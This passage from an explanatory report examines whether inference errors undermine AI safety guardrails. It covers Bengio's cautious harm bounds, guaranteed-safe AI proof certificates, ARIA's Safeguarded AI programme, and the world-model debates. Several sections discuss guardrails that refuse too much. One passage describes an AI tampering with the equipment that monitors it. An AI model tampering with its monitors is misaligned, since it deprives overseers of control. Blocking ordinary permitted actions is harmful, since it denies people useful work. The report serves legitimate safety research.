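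An absolute approximation only has to be within a fixed distance of the true probability, such as one percentage point. This is easy before anyone has observed anything about the plant. Ten thousand simulations with random switch settings will usually get within a point, however many switches there are, though this is of little use if the risk that matters is one in a million. Once there are observations, absolute approximation is also hard. For example, an engineer might learn that every condition holds and ask how probable it is that switch 1 is on. An estimate that is off by less than 50 points is enough to identify a position for switch 1 that occurs in at least one solution. The engineer can fix the switch there, ask about switch 2, and continue until the whole puzzle is solved. Methods that use randomness face the same difficulty, under assumptions that most experts accept.

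Searching for a plausible hypothesis in which an action causes harm can also be computationally hard. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that finding the most probable state of all the variables, given the observations, is NP-hard in general, even when the model has a short description.

In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) explain that, for a given relative accuracy, standard sampling methods need a number of trials inversely proportional to the probability being estimated. A risk of one in a million takes ten thousand times as many trials as a risk of 1%. Choosing the number of trials requires knowing roughly how small the probability is, which is what the trials are meant to find out. Rare observations increase the number of trials further. If a plant has forty gauges and the model gives each reading a 50% chance,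 independently of the others, only about one simulated plant in a trillion will match what the operator sees.

### The reply that real problems have structure

These theorems apply to methods that must work on every network. Inference can still be easy on the networks engineers care about, and for many of them it is.

One helpful property is low treewidth, which roughly measures how many variables a method has to track at once. In a pipeline where the condition of each section depends only on the section before it, the treewidth is 1, and exact inference on a thousand sections takes about a thousand small steps. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that the running time of standard methods grows in proportion to the size of the network when the treewidth is small, but exponentially with the treewidth.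 They prove that this is nearly unavoidable under a standard assumption, so no method can be fast on arbitrary networks with large treewidth. They add that some other structural property might still make particular classes of network easy.

Inference also becomes easier when no variable depends too strongly on the others. Huggins describes a second result by Dagum and Luby, from 1997, which gives a fast randomized method for relative approximation. The method applies if a variable's probabilities don't change by too large a factor when the variables that influence it change. Huggins concludes that near-certain relationships are what make inference hard. Such relationships are common in safety engineering, where an interlock, for example, is supposed to trip every time. The 1997 result doesn't cover the valve example, because the probability of an explosion is 100% if both faults are present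 and 0% otherwise, but that problem is trivial to solve because it has only four states.

Extreme probabilities can also help. *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (1993) describes a search that can stop at any time and give both an estimate and a limit on its error. It suits systems that work most of the time, because a few states then have nearly all of the probability. For example, a plant with a hundred components, each of which fails independently with probability one in a thousand, has about 10^30 possible states. But the 5,051 states with at most two failures have a combined probability of about 99.985%. If none of them leads to an explosion, the risk of one is at most about 0.015%, well below a threshold of one in a thousand. Getting the limit below one in a million requires checking all of the roughly four million states with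 up to four failures, which a computer can do easily.

This is a good answer to anyone who cites the hardness theorems as proof that safe inference is hopeless. The search also reports the total probability of the states it hasn't checked, which the reasoner that followed only the valve's most probable state did not. But this answer depends on the plant being in an ordinary condition. If an alarm goes off that the model expects only once in ten thousand cases (0.01%), the unexamined states, with a total probability of 0.015%, could account for every case in which it sounds. The earlier limit then barely constrains the present danger, and the system would have to search much further when it had the least time to do so.

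The theorems show that an accurate model doesn't in general come with a fast way to get accurate answers out of it. They don't show that any particular AI system will make a catastrophic error, because the system's questions may have structure that makes them easier to answer. A developer who relies on such structure has to show that the questions have it, which is easier when they are all about a valve than when they could be about anything in the world.

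### The assumption of logical omniscience

The standard theory of rational belief leaves out errors of inference because an ideal Bayesian reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the claim is true, then, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

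Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which only observation can resolve, from logical uncertainty, which thinking can resolve. Someone may be unsure what a computer will output because they don't know the input, which is empirical uncertainty, or because they know the program and the input but haven't worked out the result, which is logical uncertainty. For the valve, which faults are present is an empirical question. What risk the known fault rates imply is a logical question, which a reader can answer by multiplying 10% by 10%. The formula given earlier for the probability of harm accounts for uncertainty about hypotheses but not for the possibility that the system hasn't finished the calculation.

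Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950 and list Ian Hacking's 1967 work among the proposals for relaxing the rule. Under such proposals, a reasoner doesn't have to respect an implication until somebody has proved it. This allows a rational reasoner to be ignorant of mathematics, but it doesn't determine which probability to use before a proof exists.

Logical induction is an attempt to fill that gap. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probabilities as the prices. Roughly, they require that no trader who uses a fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at those prices. They prove that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that many desirable properties follow. For example, if digits far along in π are too hard to predict,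 the algorithm learns to assign each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns many patterns long before it could check the individual cases.

However, most of these properties hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their result "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that consistency in the limit is not enough, because a reasoner could be 100% sure of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it could run the program, and still become consistent eventually. Bengio's guarantee of convergence has the same limitation.

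Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for doubt that more computing could remove. They propose making the guardrail stricter when this uncertainty is high, which requires the system to estimate how far its answer might be from the one its world model implies.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

People who assess the risk of disasters face the same problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The number is only right if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

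P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

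An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In predicting an asteroid impact, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics, the model would describe the positions and speeds of particular bodies, and the calculation would work out whether they collide. Ord and colleagues assume that calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds and write

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

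where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose, and C means that the calculations are correct. For an AI system with a perfect world model, the first two terms would equal 1. The chance of a calculation error would remain, and it could easily be larger than the risk that the system reports.

"Probing the Improbable" gives the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 as an example of a calculation error. Control software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units, while the NASA software it communicated with expected metric ones. This mismatch led to the loss of the spacecraft even though the theory of gravity was correct.

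Such errors are not rare. Studies of hospitals suggest that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though lives may depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful, but they still consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate. They examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

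Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculation puts a risk at almost zero, an error is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly any other value would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should treat hazardous experiments, applies this reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the probability it gives.

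This supports Bengio's general claim better than it supports his specific worry about missing modes. Most of the calculation errors that Ord and colleagues describe are human slips and software bugs, and a faster computer wouldn't have prevented the confusion over units. But they also describe errors from numerical approximations, which are closer to what an inference network does. In these, a program replaces continuous equations with values on a grid, and the size of the resulting error isn't always known.

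The formula also limits what a guardrail can achieve. If its calculations have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong, and an action approved in that case has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, then the real risk of an approved action is at least one in a hundred thousand, even if the guardrail calculates one in a billion. Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments for the same conclusion, because they are less likely to all be flawed. An AI system could similarly apply several inference methods to one world model. This would help little if the methods tended to miss the same hypotheses. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, for example, the robot predictors all failed to foresee the same collision.

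## The view that inference need only be cautious or checkable

An inference error is dangerous only if it makes a harmful action look safe. Some researchers therefore accept that inference will be imperfect and try to limit the harm its mistakes can do. One approach is to judge each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, so that the system refuses when in doubt. Another is to let an unreliable system search for a proof that an action is safe, but to take the action only if a simple program has checked the proof. Bengio has worked on both approaches, largely because he considers inference errors so dangerous.

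### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

In the Bayesian-oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues introduce the cautious approach with an imaginary committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one unknown member's theory is correct. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the member who is right. If they instead adopt the highest harm probability that any member gives, their estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the full method also accounts for their posterior probabilities.

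Suppose an AI system proposes a new coolant for a power plant, and three hypotheses about the coolant fit the evidence.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Chance of serious harm | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coolant is stable | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| It slowly corrodes the pipes | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| It reacts with the pipe lining | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The average risk is 0.52%, and the risk under the worst plausible hypothesis is 50%. With either figure, a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1% stops the coolant.

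Suppose that approximate inference drops the third hypothesis, which makes it a missing mode. The other two probabilities rise slightly to add up to 100%, and the average falls to 0.018%. The worst remaining hypothesis gives exactly 0.1%, which does not exceed the threshold. Both guardrails now allow the coolant, because even a cautious guardrail protects only against hypotheses that inference finds.

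Caution does help when inference finds a hypothesis but underrates it. If the system gives the third hypothesis 0.1% instead of 1%, the average is about 0.07% and the averaging guardrail allows the coolant. The cautious guardrail still uses the 50% figure, as long as it counts a hypothesis with 0.1% probability as plausible.

### What the harm bounds guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove limits on how far a cautious estimate can fall below the true risk. They assume that one of the system's hypotheses, H\*, generated the data and has a prior probability above zero. They also assume that the system has the exact posterior. There may be infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and nobody needs to know which one is H\*.

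The simpler result is for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging distribution, and it requires that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution. For an action a, let Hc be the hypothesis with the largest value of P(H | D) × P(harm | a, H, D). Then, with probability 1, there is some number N such that from the Nth observation onwards

P(harm | a, H\*, D) ≤ P(harm | a, Hc, D)

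With enough independent data, the true hypothesis, H\*, ends up with a higher posterior than any other. If Hc is a different hypothesis, it has a lower posterior than H\*, but its product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high as that of H\*.

The theorem does not give the size of N. Before N observations, the true hypothesis may look implausible, and the system may choose an Hc that is too optimistic. The assumption of independent data is also unrealistic for an AI system that acts, because its actions affect what it observes next.

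For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker fact. For any small probability δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. Misleading data can make the truth look implausible for a while, but they are unlikely to make it look extremely implausible. For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 10% and δ is 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.5%.

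This leads to a weak bound that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

P(harm | a, H\*, D) ≤ sup_H [P(H | D) × P(harm | a, H, D)] / (δ × P(H\*))

Here sup_H means the largest value over all the hypotheses, or the limit they approach if none is largest. In the coolant example, the largest product is 0.5%. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 10% and δ is 5%, the denominator is also 0.5%, so the bound is 100% and rules nothing out.

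The stronger bound uses a shortlist. The system ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(H\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

P(harm | a, H\*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, H, D) on the shortlist

With α at 5%, the coolant shortlist contains only the two milder hypotheses, and the guardrail approves the coolant. With the same prior and δ as before, the guarantee requires α below 0.5%. At that level, the shortlist also includes the third hypothesis, and the guardrail blocks the coolant.

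A shortlist can also protect against a danger that cannot be detected from data in advance. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis on which harm means actual harm with one on which it means whatever the monitoring equipment records. The two make the same predictions until the equipment first fails, so both will probably stay on the shortlist until then if α is small enough. The system could then refuse to tamper with the equipment, provided that tampering is harm under the true hypothesis.

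### When the truth is not on the list

Statisticians use the term realizability for the assumption that the list includes the truth. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the system considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After a thousand tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 25, and a difference of just 12 makes the system more than 99% sure of one of the false hypotheses. However many more tosses it sees, the system will keep switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

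With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the data best. That may be good enough for forecasting, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a hypothesis can predict ordinary operation very well and still be wrong about an accident that has never happened.

No developer can check that a list contains a complete and correct account of a power plant and everything that might affect it. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a full theory would usually be too large to compute with anyway. They hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for one hypothesis that gets everything right, but Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

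They assume an exact posterior, which is just as demanding. They note that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The system would also have to search for a cautious hypothesis every time it considered an action. They suggest amortized inference for both tasks but leave open how to correct for its errors.

### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that pay, but the agent doesn't know which ones do. It starts with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about this and updates them after every payout. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but if a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent favours machines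 it expects to pay well, which are also the most likely to explode.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 games. One averaged over the hypotheses, one used the bound for independent data, and one used the shortlist. The fourth used the true hypothesis, which would not be available in practice. A game ended if the guardrail rejected all ten machines.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. A 10% risk in each of 25 rounds adds up to a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so the threshold for a single action has to be much lower than the acceptable overall risk. The averaging guardrail allowed no explosions at strict thresholds but frequent ones at looser thresholds.

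The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging, and sometimes did worse on both deaths and reward. The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative as a shortlist with a very small α, although the game violates that guardrail's assumptions.

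A separate run measured how often the shortlist overestimated the true risk. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the theorem guarantees an overestimate at least 90% of the time only if α is about one in ten thousand. For larger values of α, the shortlist overestimated far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for machines with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large, and most of the overestimates came from safer machines. A guardrail can therefore overestimate risk most of the time and still underestimate it for the more dangerous actions.

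The game provides little evidence that caution makes up for poor inference. As Bengio points out, the settings were simple enough for exact Bayesian calculations. No hypothesis was missing, and even then the cautious guardrails had no clear advantage over averaging.

### Proofs that are easier to check than to find

The other approach requires positive evidence of safety before the system acts. In the version Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", a verifier has to show that the AI system, or one particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. In the strongest versions, the verifier produces a certificate, a formal proof that a program can check line by line.

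Suppose a tank loses a tenth of its pressure every minute, while a pump adds up to 1 unit. The tank starts at 10 units or below and bursts above 12. Simulating the tank for a day would test only one pattern of pumping, but a certificate can cover every pattern for any length of time. Here, the certificate is the claim that the pressure never exceeds 10. If the pressure is at most 10 now, it will be at most 9 + 1 = 10 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

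The search that proposed the number 10 does not have to be reliable. If it had wrongly proposed that the pressure never exceeds 8, the check would have failed, because a pressure of 8 units can become 7.2 + 1 = 8.2. The system would then have had no certificate and would not have started the pump. So long as the checker works, a mistake in finding the proof leads to a refusal. This is the main advantage over a cautious posterior, where a mistake can lead to approval.

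Dalrymple and colleagues say that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, just as finding a needle in a haystack is much harder than recognizing a needle. They say that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the result without understanding the proof or the AI system that wrote it. For a plant with hundreds of variables, a neural network might search for a function of all of them that serves the same purpose as the number 10.

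Checking a proof is easy relative to its length, but the proof may be very long. In the earlier example of a plant with n switches, one dangerous setting is enough to show that an explosion is possible, and anyone can check it quickly. A proof that no setting is dangerous must cover all 2^n of them. Sometimes a short proof exists, for instance if an explosion would need switch 4 to be both on and off. Most computer scientists believe that for some plants there is no short proof.

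Certificates could also make up for the main weakness of the cautious approach. Bengio mentions a "branch-and-bound certificate" for the maximum probability of harm. Branch and bound divides the possibilities into groups and calculates an upper limit for each. If a group's limit is low enough, the system can set the group aside without examining its members. In the coolant example, a certificate would have to cover every hypothesis, including any that the system had never considered individually. If the uncovered hypotheses could have a combined probability of 1%, the risk could be as high as 1% and the guardrail would block the coolant. It is difficult to calculate limits low enough to be useful for groups that contain enormous numbers of hypotheses.

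Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. At level 6, inference is certain to cover everything only if it runs forever. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the developers know how much the system has left uncovered after a finite time.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves a claim about the model. If the real tank loses only 5% of its pressure per minute, the pressure can rise from 10 to above 12 in five minutes and burst the tank, even though the proof is still valid.

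Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for part of this problem. If a proof covers n steps and the world model has a probability of at most e of being wrong at each step, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a proof that covers a thousand steps guarantees only a 37% probability. Raising that to 99.9% requires an e of about one in a million, and the proof does not help anyone find out what e is.

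They also report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. One remedy is to extend verification to the chips and sensors, which requires an accurate model of those too.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and he would rather spend that effort on identifying specific threats. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about the world would be hard to get even if they did. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that verification will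 provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. It can also allow for a set of behaviours, for example by requiring the proof to hold for anything a person might do within some range. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but it does not make the explicit model accurate.

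Their other reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need good models of the world, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system could carry out a dangerous plan with a model that is right about only one route to its goal, while a safety proof requires a model that is right about every route to harm. People may also be unable to audit an AI system's own model.

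In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, Dalrymple describes the aim as proving that a bad outcome is improbable "if science is true". He thinks existing science is good enough for this at the scale of power grids and factories, though scientists would have to put it into a form that computers can use, then audit the result. The model wouldn't need to simulate the future in detail. It might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, even though it couldn't forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

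### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the certificate approach in this report's sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme. Dalrymple designed it for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

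In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a funding competition for specialized AI systems shortly before applications closed because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The Safeguarded AI programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned call for projects that would control physical systems and made cybersecurity its first application.

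Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a call for cybersecurity projects, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

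Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can describe software much more exactly than a chemical plant. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and the programme is betting that AI can change this. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

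The programme has not yet shown that certificates can make a general-purpose AI system safe. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the programme's work on world models was still almost entirely theoretical and that he expected useful tools at the end of 2027. In 2022 he predicted that the whole approach would take five to ten years. He now thinks this is too late for its original purpose of preventing the release of an extremely dangerous AI system.

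### The cost of refusing

Both approaches gain safety by refusing some actions. If the plant's owners in the coolant example accept risks of up to 1%, the average risk of 0.52% is acceptable, and there is a 99% probability that the true risk is 0.1% or less. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible hypothesis still blocks the coolant.

The problem gets worse with a realistic list of hypotheses. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit in a hypothesis's description. A true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen characters of text, would start with a probability of around 10^-30. For the shortlist to include it with 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 4 × 10^-32. Almost any hypothesis could then get onto the shortlist, and a single far-fetched one could block an action.

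Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple hypotheses might treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit any amount of data. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe actions, but they leave open whether anyone can limit how much this kind of caution would hinder an agent.

Certificates have a similar drawback. If engineers know only that the tank loses between 5% and 10% of its pressure per minute, a safety proof has to cover the 5% case. No valid proof exists for running the pump at full power. There is a valid proof if the pump adds at most 0.6 units a minute, because a pressure of 12 units then becomes at most 11.4 + 0.6 = 12. If the tank actually loses 10%, the plant gives up 40% of its pumping capacity unnecessarily.

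For many tasks, nobody can write an adequate specification. Dalrymple proposed on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that a contained superintelligence should solve only problems with a single correct answer, so that it could not hide anything in its choice of answer. Designing a protective mask, for example, might require some fifty tie-breaking criteria to leave only one best design. He guesses that such problems account for 5–12% of GDP. Solving them would be very valuable, but a company that used AI without these restrictions could do far more, and he no longer expects governments to agree that everyone should accept them.

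Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example when a system controls a pressure-relief valve. A self-driving car on a motorway can't wait for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues would give it a monitor that checks whether the assumptions in its world model still hold, and a backup system that takes over when they don't. The backup would have to meet fewer safety requirements, under weaker assumptions about the road. This works when engineers know a safe fallback in advance, such as pulling over. A safe fallback is harder to arrange for an AI system that advises on an epidemic, because delay can also kill people.

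When nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that approaches the correct value as computing power grows. A system that relies on such an estimate loses the advantage of the certificate, because a missing mode can make the estimate too low without any check failing.

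## Objections to dividing the problem into model and inference

The positions described so far assume that a system's world model and its inference can fail separately. Critics object that learning an accurate model already requires good inference, and that a trained network may not have separate parts for the two. Others accept the division but point out that a system with an accurate model and reliable inference can still do harm.

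### Learning a model takes inference

Computing a posterior from data is itself a kind of inference, so a system with unreliable inference should also end up with an inaccurate model. If so, a system with an accurate model but unreliable inference might be impossible.

The valve example shows how this could happen. Suppose a system has records of 100 opened valves, five of which exploded, but nobody recorded which faults they had. On one theory, the two faults are independent, so 1% of valves explode. On the other, corrosion often causes both faults, so 5% explode. Five explosions in 100 are about 62 times as probable on the corrosion theory, but calculating this requires summing over the possible hidden states of each valve. A system that follows only the most probable state assumes that every valve is free of faults. Explosions are then impossible on both theories, so the records can't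 help it choose between them. This shortcut, which earlier produced a wrong answer from a correct model, here prevents the system from learning the correct model.

In language models, too, the world model can depend on inference. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that simulate the environments other AI agents work in, and argues that predicting the next state accurately requires reasoning. For example, to predict what a program will print, a model may have to work through the program.

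The objection does not apply when people supply the model. A Go program that is given the rules and sees the whole board has no hypotheses to weigh, but it can still lose through poor inference.

Some learned models are almost as clear a case. Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind guaranteed safe AI, points out that learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. A network could learn from recorded games how each move changes the board. Engineers could then test it on new moves and estimate how often it is wrong, without knowing which side is winning. Learning the rules requires inference about only one move at a time, while playing well requires it over long sequences. A system can therefore combine an accurate model with unreliable inference if learning the model requires easier inference than using it. The valve example doesn't meet this condition, because learning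 from the records and estimating the risk both require a sum over hidden faults.

A more general reply is to define the model as a target that the system tries to approximate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish the true data-generating process, the exact posterior given the prior and the data, and the trained network's approximation of that posterior. The posterior can differ from the true process because of too little data or a bad prior, and the network can differ from the posterior because computing power is limited. Both gaps are well defined even if a single network handles both modeling and inference.

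This definition makes the distinction stable, but it changes what "accurate model" means. The exact posterior may be excellent even though no machine has computed it. The system that couldn't learn from the valve records would count as having an inference error, even if an engineer inspecting it found a false theory about valves.

Perfect inference would make the network match the posterior, but even unlimited observation can fit several causal theories. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* treats this as a serious obstacle to Scientist AI. A commenter replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. More computing power would not settle this dispute, because it is about evidence and assumptions.

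### Networks without separate parts

Bengio and Hu think language models merge the world model with inference, and that a better design could avoid this weakness. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions a related separation. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, he guesses that the distinction between a "world model" and an "agent" "isn't going to be very real in practice". He argues that an AI system can only become good at reasoning about the world if it acts as an agent when it reasons, as people do. Someone working on a hard problem, for example, has to choose which lead to follow and when to give up.

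Greenblatt divides the problem differently from Bengio and Hu, but his point also applies to their design, because an inference machine that chooses what to think about is making decisions and can make them badly.

Recent systems often combine the model and inference. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that video generators and "world-action models" have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions. Some models predict future observations and actions together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* explores both keeping the agent separate from the world model and unifying the two, so developers can still choose either design.

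Skalse replied to Greenblatt that a separate world model only needs to predict the variables that matter to the safety specification. For example, engineers can prove that a cryptographic protocol is secure, under some assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Greenblatt answered that conventional tools already handle such cases. He thinks a world model would have to be very capable itself to check much more than those tools can, because almost anything in the world can affect whether an action is safe.

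Skalse gives the example of a detailed model of the human body, which might be enough to determine whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if it included nothing else about the world. He adds that even if scientists had such a model today, they could not use it for inference at scale. The example therefore supports a separate world model for a narrow purpose, but it also shows that inference would still be a problem.

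### What "General agents contain world models" proves

A network with no separate world model might still contain one implicitly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals contains one.

The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

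The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot will pull a lever 100 times and must first choose one of two goals, either that the lever jams at most k times or that it jams more than k times. A competent robot picks "at most k" when k is high and "more than k" when k is low. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the lever jams.

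If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0 gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an equally accurate estimate if it can handle goals about ten times as long.

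The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million and n is 10,001, the error can be up to 14 times the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may never have learned some improbable transitions. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about a rare catastrophe.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the same claim for environments the agent can only partly observe.

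The theorem doesn't show whether a bad decision came from a bad model or from bad use of a good one. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Two systems could both open the valve, one because its model rules out the two faults occurring together, and the other because it has the correct probabilities but considers only the most probable state. If they behave alike in every situation, no method that relies on behaviour alone can tell them apart.

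A variant of the theorem comes closer. It recovers the agent's own world model by assuming that the agent's plans are nearly as good as possible according to that model, rather than according to the truth. In principle, an engineer could recover the model from simple goals, work out what it implies the agent should do for a harder one, and check whether the agent does it. If it didn't, the engineer would have found an inference error. But the variant assumes a limit on how badly the agent plans, so the engineer would need other evidence that the agent's inference on the simple goals was reasonably good.

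### The specification as a third condition

A system with a perfect model and perfect inference can still do harm if its specification is wrong. Suppose opening the valve releases a toxic gas into a nearby town. The world model predicts this, and inference correctly puts its probability at 100%. If the specification counts only explosions as harm, the guardrail lets the valve open.

This is a good objection to the claim that a model and inference are sufficient for safety, but few people make that claim. Dalrymple and colleagues already list the specification as a separate component. Even if a specification is necessary, the question remains whether inference errors are dangerous when the specification is right.

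Writing a specification overlaps with building a model. A rule against poisoning people is useful only if the world model represents people being poisoned and the guardrail can find that representation. In the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Greenblatt argues that almost all of the interesting work is knowing whether a hypothesis predicts harm. He says that people with access to the right variables could usually judge for themselves whether an outcome was harmful.

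### A diamond that only the camera can see

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting a system to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In their main example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to control. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then searches for a sequence that leaves the diamond in view.

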